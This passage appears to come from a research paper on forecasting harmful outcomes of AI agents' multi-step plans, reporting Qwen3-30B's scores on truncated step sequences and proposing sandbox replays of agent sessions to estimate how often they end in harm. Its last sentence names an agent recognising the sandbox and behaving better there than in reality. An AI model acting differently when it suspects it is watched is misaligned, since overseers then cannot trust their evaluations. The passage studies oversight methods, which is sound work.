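The test provides little evidence on whether reasoning closes the gap in length, because even the full sequences have at most ten steps. Forecasting was harder further from the harmful act. When Qwen3-30B answered directly after seeing only the first 40% of the visible steps, its average score fell from 0.80 to about 0.27. The hidden aim also creates a gap in information, which reasoning can close only if the steps contain clues to that aim.

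A developer could copy a real agent's session into a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real systems, and let the agent continue. Running several copies would give an estimate of how often the plan ends in harm, including the effects of tool failures and user replies that the overseer might not have imagined. This is usually better than a forecast if the sandbox is realistic and there is time to wait. But if the agent recognises the sandbox, it may behave better there than it would in the real session.
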